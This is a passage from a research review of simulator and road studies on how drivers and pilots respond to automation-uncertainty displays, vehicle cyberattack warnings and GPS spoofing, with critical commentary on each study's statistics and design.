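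One group had an uncertainty display in the instrument cluster, a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it. The rate was 50 beats per minute in clear air and rose to 140 in the thickest fog. The display turned red for half a second whenever the rate went up. The designers preferred a pulse to a face because a face would need slightly different expressions to show several levels, and people find those hard to tell apart.

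The automation failed once, at the end. Both groups then received a takeover request with a picture and a sound, seven seconds before the car would have hit a stationary vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so the drivers couldn't simply swerve. At 70 mph, the car would travel about 220 metres in seven seconds, more than twice the visibility at that moment, so the drivers had to start responding before they could see the stationary vehicle.

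Drivers with the heartbeat kept a minimum time to collision of 2.8 seconds on average, against 1.6 seconds for the others, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation (effect size 0.77). They also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared against 2.5 (effect size 0.96). But they touched the controls only slightly sooner, after 2.1 seconds instead of 2.4, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

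The drivers with the heartbeat probably took over more safely because they already knew what was around them. When the researchers froze the simulation halfway through the drive, blanked the screens and asked about the traffic, the heartbeat group answered more questions correctly. Eye tracking shows that they knew more because they had watched the road more. Between the clear stretch and the foggy stretch just before the takeover request, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by about 22 percentage points, and the share they spent looking at the tablet fell by about as much. The other group's attention didn't change significantly.

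Yet both groups were driving through the same fog. The experimenter periodically asked everyone to rate their current trust in the automation as a percentage. The heartbeat group's ratings varied with the visibility, while the others trusted the car as much in thick fog as in clear air. They may not have realised that fog affects a car's sensors, or they may have been too absorbed in the tablet to think about it. This insensitivity is the low resolution of trust that Lee and See describe, and a rather crude display was enough to improve it.

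Drivers who had the heartbeat display completed fewer search tasks, even in clear air when it was at its slowest, because they kept checking whether it had changed. They spent 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at it. On a standard workload questionnaire, they reported more effort than the other group, though not significantly more of anything else, and in interviews they complained about the constant checking. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking for long in a car that almost never fails. They cite earlier research in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes. The drive in their study lasted 20 minutes and ended in the thickest fog for everyone, so it can't show what would happen after a month of uneventful commuting.

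### Displays that people use to look away

The most serious challenge to uncertainty displays comes from a much larger experiment with a more enjoyable second task. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) had 215 people sit in a full-sized car in a simulator and watch one-minute documentaries on a simulated head-up display, which puts an image in the driver's view of the road. Three large screens around the car showed film of a real 14-minute drive from the city centre to the suburbs.

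One of the four groups of participants had only the video. The second also had coloured bars beside it, which grew and turned from green to red as the car's supposed uncertainty increased. For the third, a message to check the environment replaced the picture whenever uncertainty was high, but the sound continued. The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

People with only the video looked at it for an average of 473 seconds, compared with 512 for those who also had the bars, 376 for those who had interruptions and 355 for those who had both. Interruptions reduced the time spent on the video by more than 90 seconds. The bars alone may have increased it, but the confidence interval runs from 48 seconds less than the video-only group to 126 seconds more, so they may have made no difference.

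The stronger claim, that the bars drew people's attention away from the road, is based on moving heatmaps of where each group was looking. Gerber watched these repeatedly in slow motion and discussed his observations with his colleagues. He judged that people with the bars were slower to look at other road users, and clearly late in looking at a pedestrian who seemed about to step into the road. This reading is plausible and worrying, but the displays were visible in the recordings, so he knew which group he was watching.

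The evidence for interruptions is better. People whose video was interrupted looked at it less, partly because it disappeared during the interruptions. But both interrupted groups still looked at it less when Gerber and colleagues counted only the periods when every group's video was playing. After an interruption, people kept glancing up at the road without being prompted. They didn't seem to resent the interruptions, since all four groups gave the system almost the same usability score and remembered the documentaries about equally well.

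Looking at the road more may not have helped participants notice what was there. They also had to press a button whenever they saw a green sign with a white cross, which the researchers had added to the street scenes. The interrupted groups did no better at this than the others, although the signs were mainly meant to give people a reason to look up. The researchers did not test how well anyone took over driving. The video was partly transparent and lay over the road scene, so the eye tracker couldn't distinguish watching a documentary from looking through it at the car in front.

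The position of the displays may partly explain why the heartbeat made people look up when the coloured bars didn't. People had to interrupt the tablet search to check the heartbeat, and once they had looked up, they could easily look at the road as well. The bars were next to the video, so people could check them while watching the documentary. The Loughborough participants also had reason to expect an emergency, because they had spent half an hour or more in practice drives that included some. In the filmed drive, the bars rose and fell with the traffic, but the car got through every junction by itself, so people may have learned that red bars didn't require them to do anything.

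*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, found a similar loss of attention with a different display. The study tested 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in the same type of simulator that Hopkins used. The second task was to pick phrases from a list on a touchscreen. The automation was Level 2, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

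A third of the drivers saw only whether the automation was on. Another third had a capability display, with green bars on the road ahead that showed how hard the car in front could brake before the automation couldn't cope. If the automation could no longer cope, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and three beeps sounded. The remaining drivers had all of this plus a small map of the surrounding traffic that marked possible conflicts.

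An attentive driver could see the situations coming, such as when a car in the next lane closed in on a slow truck and would probably pull out. The takeover request came only when the conflict had begun, so drivers who wanted more time had to read the traffic. Three raters watched recordings of the drivers' hands and feet and judged whether each driver had acted or got ready before then. Compared with the basic display, the odds of doing so were about a quarter as high with the capability display and 2.6 times as high with the map added. No driver with the capability display intervened before a conflict began, though a few moved a hand or foot into position and waited for the alarm.

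Waiting worked only in the more serious conflicts. When the automation couldn't handle a conflict and issued a takeover request, drivers with the capability display kept a longer minimum gap to the vehicle in front than drivers with the basic display, though the difference was only just significant. Drivers with the map did better still. In milder conflicts, which the automation could handle without a takeover request, drivers with the capability display ended up with shorter gaps than either of the other groups.

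This result also makes the head-up display study harder to interpret. If an accurate takeover request always follows, people who watch more of a video may still take over well, as Helldin's drivers did. Their reduced attention to the road matters when the request fails to come.

### Trust, workload and experience

Trust ratings are little help in judging which display is better. Gerber and colleagues point out that the uncertain face used by Beller and colleagues raised trust, while the bars used by Helldin and colleagues lowered it. Helldin and colleagues argued that the lower trust was an improvement because it was better calibrated, and they may well be right. The heartbeat study is more informative than either because it recorded whether trust changed with the fog.

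In the second Toronto experiment, the capability display raised trust by 1.6 points on a seven-point scale compared with the basic display, and drivers rated it more satisfying than either alternative. But they also looked least at the warning signs in traffic when they used it, so a carmaker that chose among the three displays by customer survey would probably pick the wrong one.

Workload doesn't neatly explain the pattern. The heartbeat required more effort but improved the takeover, while the coloured bars were meant to be less intrusive and didn't improve attention. In a study by He and colleagues, workload scores averaged 40 out of 100 with the basic display, 31 with the capability display and 35 with the map, but they varied so much between people that these differences may be due to chance. What the effort goes into may matter more. A driver who keeps checking a pulse and then the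 road does extra work but learns something about the traffic. If a display does the checking, it saves the driver that work but leaves them knowing less.

Driving experience may affect how well people can use the information. With the traffic map, experienced drivers kept longer gaps than novices, even though they took more long glances at the touchscreen. Novices with the map took fewer long glances than novices without it, but didn't keep clearly longer gaps. He and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers understood the map faster. This is at most a hint, because there were only eight people in each combination of display and experience, and the experienced drivers were 13 years older on average. But it fits the common observation that a diagram of traffic is most useful to someone who already knows how traffic behaves. Hopkins tested only people in their late twenties who were new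 to the automation, so her results may not apply to teenagers or to people who have used lane keeping for years.

### Signals that don't need a glance

Designers can use another sense, such as touch, so that drivers don't have to look at a gauge. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), a Delft master's thesis written with Honda's research institute in Germany, tested a belt with 16 small vibrating motors that signaled the direction of approaching vehicles. If a vehicle was catching up in the left lane, the motor on the left of the driver's back began to vibrate when the time to collision reached nine seconds, and the vibration got stronger as that time shrank.

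When the system detected a vehicle ahead but could not identify its lane, the belt's vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions once a second. This sweep conveyed the uncertainty without a separate gauge. Once the system could identify the lane, the vibration settled on one spot.

Fourteen people tried it in a simulator. They steered and braked themselves, so this was not a test of takeovers, and they had no second task. The instruction was to drive at 120 km/h where possible, in fog that limited their view to 33 metres. Driessen compared three versions of the belt by how close people came to slower vehicles in their lane:

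| What the belt signalled in fog | Average minimum time to collision |
|---|---|
| Exact direction, but only for vehicles within 33 metres | 1.2 seconds |
| Vague direction beyond 33 metres, exact direction within it | 2.6 seconds |
| Exact direction at any distance | 3.9 seconds |

The slower vehicles were travelling at 80 km/h, so drivers at the target speed closed in on them at 11 metres a second. A belt limited to 33 metres gave drivers about three seconds' warning, while the vague signal began nine seconds ahead. The six extra seconds unsurprisingly helped people who couldn't see. The more useful finding is that they could act on a vague signal and rated it almost as useful as the exact one. But their margin was 1.3 seconds shorter than with the exact signal, and they reported a higher workload.

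The belt's uncertain signal also made drivers look at their mirrors more in fog when a vehicle came from behind. In rain, which limited the system's sensors but not the driver's view, the effect was weaker and may have been chance, and people were indifferent to the signal. Most seemed to understand that the system was sometimes unsure, but one participant couldn't tell whether the belt was signaling uncertainty or just behaving unclearly. Another would have liked to own one and expected to be tempted to drive faster with it, which would be the same trade Helldin's drivers made.

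Sound has a more limited role in these experiments. In both Toronto studies and the heartbeat study, it accompanied the final takeover request but did not track uncertainty during the drive. This is sensible because a driver looking at a tablet can hear a beep, but a tone that rose and fell with the fog for 20 minutes would presumably be hard to tolerate.

Another approach keeps the display visual but overlays it on the road, where the driver should be looking anyway. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, designed a display with separate markings for two functions. An overlay along the lane represented steering, and bars on the road ahead represented speed and braking. Most displays show a single reading for the whole car, so a driver's doubt about one function can spread to the others. Separate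 markings might help drivers judge each function separately, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend.

So far this design has been tested on a desktop screen, where 46 people put pictures of the markings at three levels in order. The study compared 11 ways of showing the levels, including colour, size, transparency, sharpness and flashing speed. Colour gave the most consistent order, scoring 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed out of a maximum of 1. Blurring, which works well for uncertain data on maps, scored only 0.59 for the speed bars. This makes sense because blurring helps doubtful data fade into the background, as a mapmaker wants, while a car's display of uncertainty needs to attract the driver's attention.

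In pilot tests, people had struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability, so the researchers asked participants to sort the pictures by urgency instead. The result therefore shows that people agree on which colours look urgent, but not that they would take a red lane marking to mean the steering was unreliable and the brakes were fine.

### Displays that were always right

In nearly all of these experiments, the display was more accurate than a real one could be, because the experimenter had scripted the uncertainty. The heartbeat display followed the exact visibility set in the simulator, and the belt's signal became vague at exactly 33 metres. Hopkins chose the timing of her bars in trial runs with graduate students, counting back from a failure she had planned. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the positions and speeds of other vehicles came directly from the simulator,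 and the takeover requests were never wrong.

Drivers learn that they can rely on a scripted display. In Hopkins's drives, the bars fell below level six only before a failure, so taking over at level four was always the right decision. Detectors built for robots flag many runs that succeed and miss many that fail. If a real car's bars behaved like that, they would sometimes drop to level three and recover, and sometimes stay full until the car left its lane. The gains in takeover time and time to collision are therefore probably close to the most such displays can achieve.

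The head-up display study had the least artificial pattern of uncertainty. Eighteen specialists in automated driving watched the film and turned a mouse wheel as the situation became more or less stable. Some rated the road environment, and others rated how hard the scene would be for a machine to perceive, or for a machine or a person to decide about. Their average rating rose and fell irregularly, as a real estimate might, although no sensor had produced it. In the same study, a visual display without interruptions failed to make people look up. One study can't establish that the irregularity was the reason, but the next test could give the heartbeat or the seven bars the same irregular pattern and end with a real takeover.

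The experiments with a takeover request also did not test silent failures, because the request came whenever the driver had to act. During a competent spoofing attack, the gauge stays full and the car does not beep. A driver without a gauge might glance up occasionally out of general unease, but one who had learned that a full gauge meant it was safe to read would probably still be reading when the car left its lane.

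## Do cyberattack warnings help drivers?

Four kinds of help for drivers facing a cyberattack are easy to confuse. Awareness means knowing beforehand that an attack might happen. In training, people learn what attacks can do and practise a response. A warning comes from the car when it detects an attack. Instructions are the steps to take, given in advance or as part of the warning. Most experiments combine several of these. If a warning that ends with "pull over" works, either the warning itself or the instruction could be the reason.

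Researchers scripted the events in all the experiments below, as in most tests of uncertainty displays, so no car had to detect an attack.

### Drivers who notice but don't stop

*Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022), a master's thesis from Colorado State University, studied how drivers respond to cyberattacks without any warning. Twenty people supervised a simulated Level 2 car. They knew they should take over if necessary, but not that the study was about cyberattacks.

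Each participant did four drives of about four minutes in random order, with a different attack in the last minute of each. In one attack, a bright light repeatedly filled the windscreen and blinded the driver and the car's sensors. In another, stickers on a stop sign kept the car from recognising it. In a third, the traffic lights at a junction switched between red and green every two seconds. In a fourth, the instrument panel kept going black.

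| Attack | Drivers who noticed | Drivers who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Switching traffic lights | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Instrument panel going black | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Altogether, drivers noticed 72 of the 80 attacks but stopped in only 37. In 34 cases they did nothing, which led to nine crashes.

Aliebrahimi used a multiple-choice question after each drive to measure whether people had noticed the event, and one of the options described it. A correct answer shows only that someone saw something odd, not that they recognised an attack. Three of the ten people who stopped at the altered sign had missed the stickers altogether and intervened because they saw that the car wasn't going to stop.

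Drivers seem to have responded to danger they could see. A junction with cars crossing it looks dangerous, but a blank instrument panel doesn't, at least while the car keeps driving normally. Aliebrahimi counted a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks. This is debatable for the blank panel, because stopping in a traffic lane is risky and the drivers had no sign that the steering or brakes had failed, though they also had no evidence that the attacker would leave them alone. In an earlier study of ten people by Zhang, Petit and Roberts, which Aliebrahimi cites, half pulled over when an attack lit the check-engine light. People may take a familiar warning light more seriously than a blank display.

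Most drivers already knew about these attacks but lacked a reason to act, so a warning that only drew attention to the attacks would have given them no new information.

Aliebrahimi argues that knowing more about cybersecurity could help. After the drives, participants rated their familiarity with terms such as spoofing, the importance of firewalls and how well protected they felt against identity theft. People with higher ratings tended to have better situation awareness. But this is a correlation among only 20 people, and the thesis reports 28 tests, covering seven ratings in each of four drives. Seven tests were significant, more than the one or two expected by chance, but the ratings that mattered changed from drive to drive. The situation awareness questions also covered things like the colour of the car behind. Knowing about encryption seems unlikely to help anyone remember that, and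 attentive people may simply do better on both.

### A warning that came after the attack

Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of a warning from the car itself, reported in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*. They recruited 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 in and around the University of Massachusetts Amherst and randomly divided them into four groups of eight. One group got training, one got warnings, one got both and one got neither. The simulator was a complete Ford Fusion surrounded by six screens. Participants did all the driving themselves, so the study did not test taking over from automation.

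After a normal drive, everyone experienced the same three attacks in the same order, each in a separate drive of three to four minutes on a four-lane rural road. In the first attack, a siren sounded although no emergency vehicle was near. In the second, the check-engine and airbag signs flickered on the dashboard. In the third, the experimenter took control of the car and made it weave between lanes. Each attack lasted two to four seconds.

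The warning, a dashboard sign and a recorded voice, came about five seconds after the attack began. For the siren and dashboard-sign attacks, the voice said "Your comfort and convenience might be impacted. Distraction might be caused." For the lane-change attacks, it said "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over." Neither message mentions an attack. Wang and colleagues write that they chose commands because these suit stressful situations, but only the lane-change message contains any.

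The researchers compared drivers' average speed in the five seconds before each attack with their average speed in the roughly 27 seconds after it. Each figure below combines two of the four groups, so half of the drivers who received a warning had also had the training.

| Average speed before and after the attack (mph) | Without warning | With warning | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
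| False siren | 39.7 → 30.8 | 40.4 → 29.7 | 41.5 → 33.9 | 38.6 → 25.7 |
| Flickering dashboard signs | 39.0 → 35.5 | 39.0 → 35.7 | 39.9 → 39.0 | 38.4 → 32.1 |
| Forced lane changes | 38.8 → 29.4 | 39.5 → 24.1 | 39.0 → 29.2 | 39.3 → 24.5 |

Warnings made a significant difference to speed only in the lane-change drive (p = .03). Drivers who got a warning slowed by 15.4 mph and the others by 9.4 mph, a difference of 6 mph, or about 10 km/h. The warning made no difference in the drive with the flickering signs.

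The results may mean that a clear command works and a vague remark about comfort doesn't, but the experiment can't establish this because the wording, the severity of the attack and the order of the drives all changed together. By the time the car began to weave, every participant had been through two attacks at the same place on the same road, and half had heard two warnings. Wang and colleagues analysed each drive separately to deal with the fixed order. This allows a fair comparison between groups within a drive, but not between drives.

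The lane-change result is also fragile. If warnings had no effect on speed, three tests like these would still produce at least one p-value of .03 or lower about 9% of the time. The paper's statistics also imply that the statistical test for the lane-change drive included only about 22 of the 32 drivers, or five or six per group. If the missing drivers had already pulled over and parked, the test left out those who had reacted most strongly.

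The warning also came too late to help anyone keep control while the car was weaving. The attack lasted two to four seconds, but the warning came after five, by which time a car at 39 mph has travelled almost 90 metres. It could only influence what drivers did once they had control of the steering again, which is reasonable to study but not what most people would expect an attack warning to do.

Finally, slowing down is only a proxy for safety. The analysis does not include crashes or how well drivers kept to their lane. Slowing to 24 mph may be sensible in a car that has just changed lanes by itself, but less so if the car behind is doing 40 mph. In the siren drive, slowing down doesn't show that drivers suspected anything was wrong, because they should also slow down for a real ambulance.

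Wang and colleagues also counted hard braking as a good response, but the warnings had contradictory effects on it. Among untrained drivers, those who were warned braked hard for 7% of the time after the siren, compared with 15% for those who weren't. After the dashboard signs, it was 8% for warned drivers and 1% for the others. The paper reports very small p-values for both differences, but these are weak evidence because they come from Poisson regression, a method for analysing counts of events. The analysis in effect treated 15% of a driver's time as 15 separate events, which makes eight drivers look like a far larger sample.

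### Ten minutes of training

The training consisted of 12 slides and took 10 to 15 minutes. It covered real incidents, why cars are vulnerable and what to do. Participants then answered questions about five situations, such as "What would you do if your vehicle changed lanes by itself?", and saw the correct answer to any they got wrong. Good answers included checking the surroundings, slowing down and pulling over.

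Training had its clearest effect on speed when the dashboard signs flickered. Drivers with training slowed down by 6 mph and the others by less than 1 mph (p = .03). After the siren, drivers with training were significantly slower overall, but they had also been slower before it sounded, and their extra reduction fell just short of significance (p = .07). In the lane-change drive, drivers with training slowed down by about 5 mph more than those without it. This difference was nearly as large as the one for warnings but was not significant (p = .29), so this drive doesn't show that only warnings work.

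*How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, by Parker, Zhang and colleagues, reports stronger results for training, but it almost certainly analyzes the same experiment as Wang's study, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Its 32 participants had the same age range, average age and mix of genders as Wang's, drove the same simulator, experienced the same attacks and heard the same messages. The two research teams also overlap.

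The second analysis is still useful because Parker and colleagues coded 11 behaviours from video, including pulling over. With training alone, the odds of pulling over were about 6.6 times as high as in the group that got neither training nor warnings. With both, the odds were about 50 times as high, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere between about 6 and several hundred. Warnings alone had no significant effect on pulling over. Drivers looked at the warnings whenever they appeared, but didn't necessarily act on them.

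The large figure for the combination suggests that a warning may be more useful to someone who has learned how to respond to it. However, Parker and colleagues compared each group with the one that got nothing, and didn't test whether the combination was better than training alone.

Some people reportedly pulled over for the siren, drove on when it stopped and pulled over again when it restarted. This is hard to reconcile with attacks that lasted at most four seconds. If some attacks recurred, the warning may not always have come too late.

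Training had an unexpected effect in the lane-change drive. People who got both training and warnings checked their mirrors or changed the number of hands on the wheel 1.4 times on average, compared with 7.4 for people who got only the warning and 3.0 for people who got neither. Wang and colleagues had hoped for more of this behaviour, and conclude that training led people to slow down at once without looking around. That would be worrying, because the training slides had told them to check their surroundings. But drivers who have parked at the roadside have less need to check their mirrors, so the low count may partly reflect how many had already stopped.

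The main weakness of the training result is that the lesson closely resembled the test. People learned what to do if the car changed lanes by itself, and shortly afterwards it did. This shows that drivers can follow fresh advice, but not whether they would remember it two years later in more difficult driving conditions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long the effect lasts.

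### A hacked truck on a real road

*Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025), another Colorado State thesis, used a real vehicle instead of a simulator and separated the effect of awareness from that of instruction. Fifty people drove a medium-sized truck, the largest that an ordinary American licence allows, along a 20-mile route. Nineteen were professionals, such as firefighters, bus drivers and commercial truck drivers. Everyone was given the cover story that the study was about recognising people by their driving style.

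About halfway along the route, the researcher in the passenger seat secretly started the attack on a quiet road with a shoulder wide enough to stop on. The speedometer and rev counter dropped to zero, all the warning lights came on, including a red "Stop" light, and a tone beeped twice a second. The brakes, steering and engine still worked normally. The attack lasted 60 seconds or until the driver stopped.

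One group of drivers was told nothing about attacks. A second was told that a cyberattack was possible and that they should respond as they normally would. The rest were also told that an attack was possible, and they were given a three-step protocol, on paper and on a screen, to check their surroundings, slow down and pull over.

| What drivers knew beforehand | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped | Average distance driven during the attack (ordinary / professional) | Average time to release the accelerator |
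|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 828 m / 520 m | 30.3 s |
| An attack is possible | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 674 m / 312 m | 16.1 s |
| An attack is possible, and what to do | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 224 m / 254 m | 7.5 s |

Awareness alone made little difference for ordinary drivers. Three of 10 aware drivers stopped, compared with one of 11 unaware drivers, a difference that could easily be chance. Awareness also did not significantly shorten the time drivers took to release the accelerator (p = .07). When drivers were also given three short instructions, all of them stopped.

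This is the strongest result in the research on drivers and cyberattacks, and it holds up where it matters most. Lanigan filled the group that knew nothing first, to keep word of the attack from spreading, so comparisons with that group are not fully randomised. But he assigned people to the other two groups at random. If the protocol had no effect on ordinary drivers, a split as uneven as three of ten against ten of ten would occur only about three times in a thousand. (*Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, an article in the *Journal of Transportation Security*, reports the same experiment, so it doesn't add a second sample.)

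The meaning of the result is less certain. The drivers had agreed to take part in a study, had just read that they should pull over in a cyberattack, and had a researcher sitting next to them, so their pulling over partly reflects obedience. The people who knew only that an attack was possible had been told to respond as they normally would, which may have encouraged them to keep going. Lanigan's measure also doesn't separate people who would have stopped after 70 seconds from those who would never have stopped.

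The hacked panel itself gave the group that knew nothing a kind of warning, with a red "Stop" light and a persistent beep, but ten of the 11 ordinary drivers drove on for a full minute. They may have taken it for an electrical glitch, since an engine rarely develops every possible fault at once. Five of the six professionals stopped. Lanigan thinks they applied their training for serious mechanical failures. If so, they didn't need to know that the cause was an attack.

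Even with the protocol, drivers took 7.5 seconds on average to release the accelerator fully, which is about 135 metres of travel at the road's 40 mph speed limit. In the heartbeat experiment by Kunze and colleagues, drivers touched the controls about two seconds after a takeover request. The two measures differ, but the drivers in the truck may have been slower because they had to connect a strange display with something they had read ten miles earlier, whereas a takeover request is a direct instruction to act. Lanigan recommends in-vehicle alerts with instructions, which might shorten this step, but he gave his instructions before the drive and didn't test an alert.

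### A ransom note on the screen

An attack can also be obvious to the driver without giving them any useful information. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) reports a Coventry University study in which 37 people did a word search on paper while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. In one drive, just as the car began to overtake, a message on the central touchscreen addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin for the return of their personal data. In another, the turn signals failed to come on during the same manoeuvre, a silent failure because nothing alerted the driver to it. A third drive had no failure.

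The automation drove properly throughout and never issued a takeover request, but people could take over whenever they liked. Nobody did so in the drive without a failure, six did after the silent failure and nine did after the ransom note. According to the paper's summary, drivers took over more often after the ransom note, but the difference between six and nine was not significant. Only one of the six who took over after the silent failure said they had noticed the missing signals. The others may have been uneasy about the overtaking manoeuvre itself.

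The ransom note more clearly affected what people paid attention to. After it appeared, 24 people went back to the word search, compared with 32 after the silent failure (p = .017). Some watched the road or the screen instead, which was arguably better than grabbing the wheel, because the car was driving well. One person took over after seeing the note and crashed 4.02 seconds after it appeared.

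A single crash is too little evidence to judge how dangerous such messages are, and the steering data are also inconclusive. People who took over after the ransom note varied the steering wheel angle about three times as much as the automation did, but people usually steer less evenly than a machine. Nobody took over in the drive without a failure, so there is no ordinary takeover to compare with.

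*How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022), which covers the same experiment, includes comments from the drivers. One asked whether the hackers had got into the tablet or the automated driving system. Another wasn't sure whether the system might resist if they tried to take back control. One said they needed some time to notice the message because of the word search, and one had expected an audio warning. Some ignored the ransom note because it seemed to be the carmaker's problem or because they knew they were in a simulator.

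People generally cared more about whether the car was safe to drive than about their data, but the ransom note contained no information about the car's safety. Payre and colleagues suggest a separate visual and acoustic warning, independent of the hacked screen, to confirm the state of the car and its automation. It would also call for assistance after the trip and tell the driver not to use the automation until further notice. The proposal is sensible, though they haven't tested it. It could also put drivers in a difficult position. If the warning says that the automation is working but should be avoided, a driver who is overtaking has to decide whether to take over at once or wait.

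### What a warning should say, and when

The drivers in Coventry were told the cause but not what to do. The truck drivers with the protocol had an instruction, and they all stopped. The message for the forced lane changes in Massachusetts also included an instruction, and it was the only one of the warnings associated with a significantly larger drop in speed. None of these comparisons is conclusive by itself, but they all suggest that drivers benefit more from knowing what to do than from knowing that someone has attacked the car.

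The right instruction depends on what the attacker has affected. Pulling over makes sense if the steering can't be trusted. If the attack only puts a ransom note on the touchscreen, that instruction might lead the driver to stop a driveable car on a motorway shoulder, which is dangerous. "Slow down" is incomplete advice for the driver of the drifting car, who also has to steer.

Timing matters even more for the drifting car in that example, whose wheels touch the line after nine seconds. If the car waited five seconds, as in the Massachusetts experiment, and then played a two-second message, the driver would have two seconds left when it ended. The instruction in that message also comes last, after the news that the driver's safety is compromised. Putting "Steer" or "Take the wheel" first would save about a second, and the explanation could follow once the driver has control.

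Warnings might not need the word "cyberattack". None of these experiments compared the same instruction with and without it. A simple test would stage the same attack for four groups of drivers and give each group a different warning: no message, "Possible cyberattack", "Slow down and pull over", or both messages. If the instruction worked just as well alone, as the behaviour of the professional truck drivers suggests it might, carmakers' task would be much easier, because the car would only need to detect which of its functions had become unreliable.

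## Do attack warnings help pilots and drone operators?

None of the experiments with drivers included a false warning, so they can't show what harm a warning does when there is no attack. An experiment with airline pilots compared a true warning, a false one and no warning. Pilots also have far more training than drivers, so studying them is a good way to test whether expertise can make up for a missing or vague warning. But they sit inside the aircraft and, in these experiments, fly it by hand, so the results show how trained people respond to a warning and aren't evidence about robots.

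Pilots already have to deal with false satellite signals. Hunt reports for CNN, in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, that the disruption has become endemic in conflict zones and affects routes near the Middle East, the Baltic and the Black Sea.

### Pilots who get no warning

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 student pilots in the simulated cockpit of a Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. Seven were beginners, 14 had a private licence (some also had an instrument rating), and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor's rating. No alarm sounded and no air traffic controller took part, because the researchers wanted to see what pilots would notice by themselves.

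Each pilot flew three scenarios. On a flight from Naples, Florida, to a small airport in Fort Myers, false distances and headings led the pilot towards a larger airport further south. On the approach to Tampa in bad weather, a false heading led the pilot towards the parallel runway, and the displayed speed was too high. After take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed airspeed fell to 60 knots and then to zero.

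Pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. A Cessna at 100 knots covers about 2.4 kilometres in that time, which matters a great deal on an approach, though perhaps not much in cruise.

The beginners averaged 52.3 seconds, the middle group 46.9 and the most experienced 42.0. Durieux and colleagues report that this effect of experience is highly significant, but their test looks like a mistake. Their F statistic of 221.90 is exactly what results from comparing the group numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, which shows only that the times are larger than the group numbers. The ten-second gap between the beginners and the most experienced group may be real, but this test isn't evidence for it.

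All the pilots seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. This was reasonable, because aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, not satellite signals, so a reading of zero in flight suggests a broken instrument. Like the professional truck drivers, pilots can respond safely without the right diagnosis, in this case by relying on another instrument. Some students instead dived steeply to regain speed they had never lost, or slowed until they risked a stall. More experienced pilots did this less often, and were more likely to use the radio when unsure.

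The simulator made the spoofing easier to detect because it could not falsify the map display, which showed the aircraft's true position and path throughout. On the flight to Fort Myers, a pilot who compared the map with the main flight display could see the diversion. In a real attack, the map would probably show the false position too.

Durieux and colleagues also looked for cognitive biases, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. One analyst coded whether each pilot's behaviour showed a bias, and the researchers say nobody has validated these codes. Starting an engine-failure procedure counted as a possible sign of bias, but the pilot may simply have guessed wrong.

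Knowing about spoofing beforehand may help. In *Utilising EEG and eye tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incident*, seafarers who received a situation awareness intervention before a simulated spoofing attack relied less on the main electronic display, checked more independent sources and completed more safe passages than a control group. The intervention prepared them for the attack but did not alert them during it.

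### A true warning, a false one and none

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) recruited 22 pilots to fly approaches to Munich in a simulator without an autopilot. They could use the data from most of the pilots. The pilots believed the study was about cockpit design.

The approach depended on a radio beacon. A needle in the cockpit points towards the beacon and swings round when the aircraft passes over it. The pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles (7 kilometres) before the beacon. In the attack, the needle swung round 8 nautical miles before the beacon. A pilot who believed the needle would think the aircraft had already passed the beacon, conclude that the turn was overdue and make it too early.

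The air traffic controller, not the aircraft, gave the warning 11 nautical miles before the beacon. The controller said that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" and that its systems might no longer be reliable. The controller then cleared the aircraft to land and forbade further radio contact, so the pilot couldn't ask what the warning meant. Gontar and colleagues made the warning vague on purpose. It was also slightly misleading, since the attack was on a beacon on the ground, not on the aircraft.

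One group of pilots experienced the attack and the other didn't. Everyone flew one test approach with the warning and one without, mixed in with three ordinary approaches. This produced all four combinations:

| Situation | Pilots who turned at the right place | Average workload (0–100) | Share of gaze on navigation instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with warning (hit) | 7 of 10 | 42 | 39% |
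| Attack without warning (miss) | 4 of 10 | 49 | 47% |
| Warning without attack (false alarm) | 8 of 11 | 37 | 23% |
| Neither | 11 of 11 | 24 | 27% |

Three more pilots turned correctly when a warning preceded the attack, and three fewer did when the warning was false. The total was 15 correct turns out of 21 both with and without a warning, so the warning had no overall effect. The paper found no significant effect within either group, and a difference of three pilots could easily be due to chance.

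If the shares in the table were accurate, a true warning would raise the chance of a correct turn by 30 percentage points and a false one would lower it by 27. Warnings would then do more good than harm only if at least 48% of them were true, which would be hard to achieve because attacks are rare. A larger sample or a harder task could give a very different threshold, but designers would need an estimate of it before they installed a warning.

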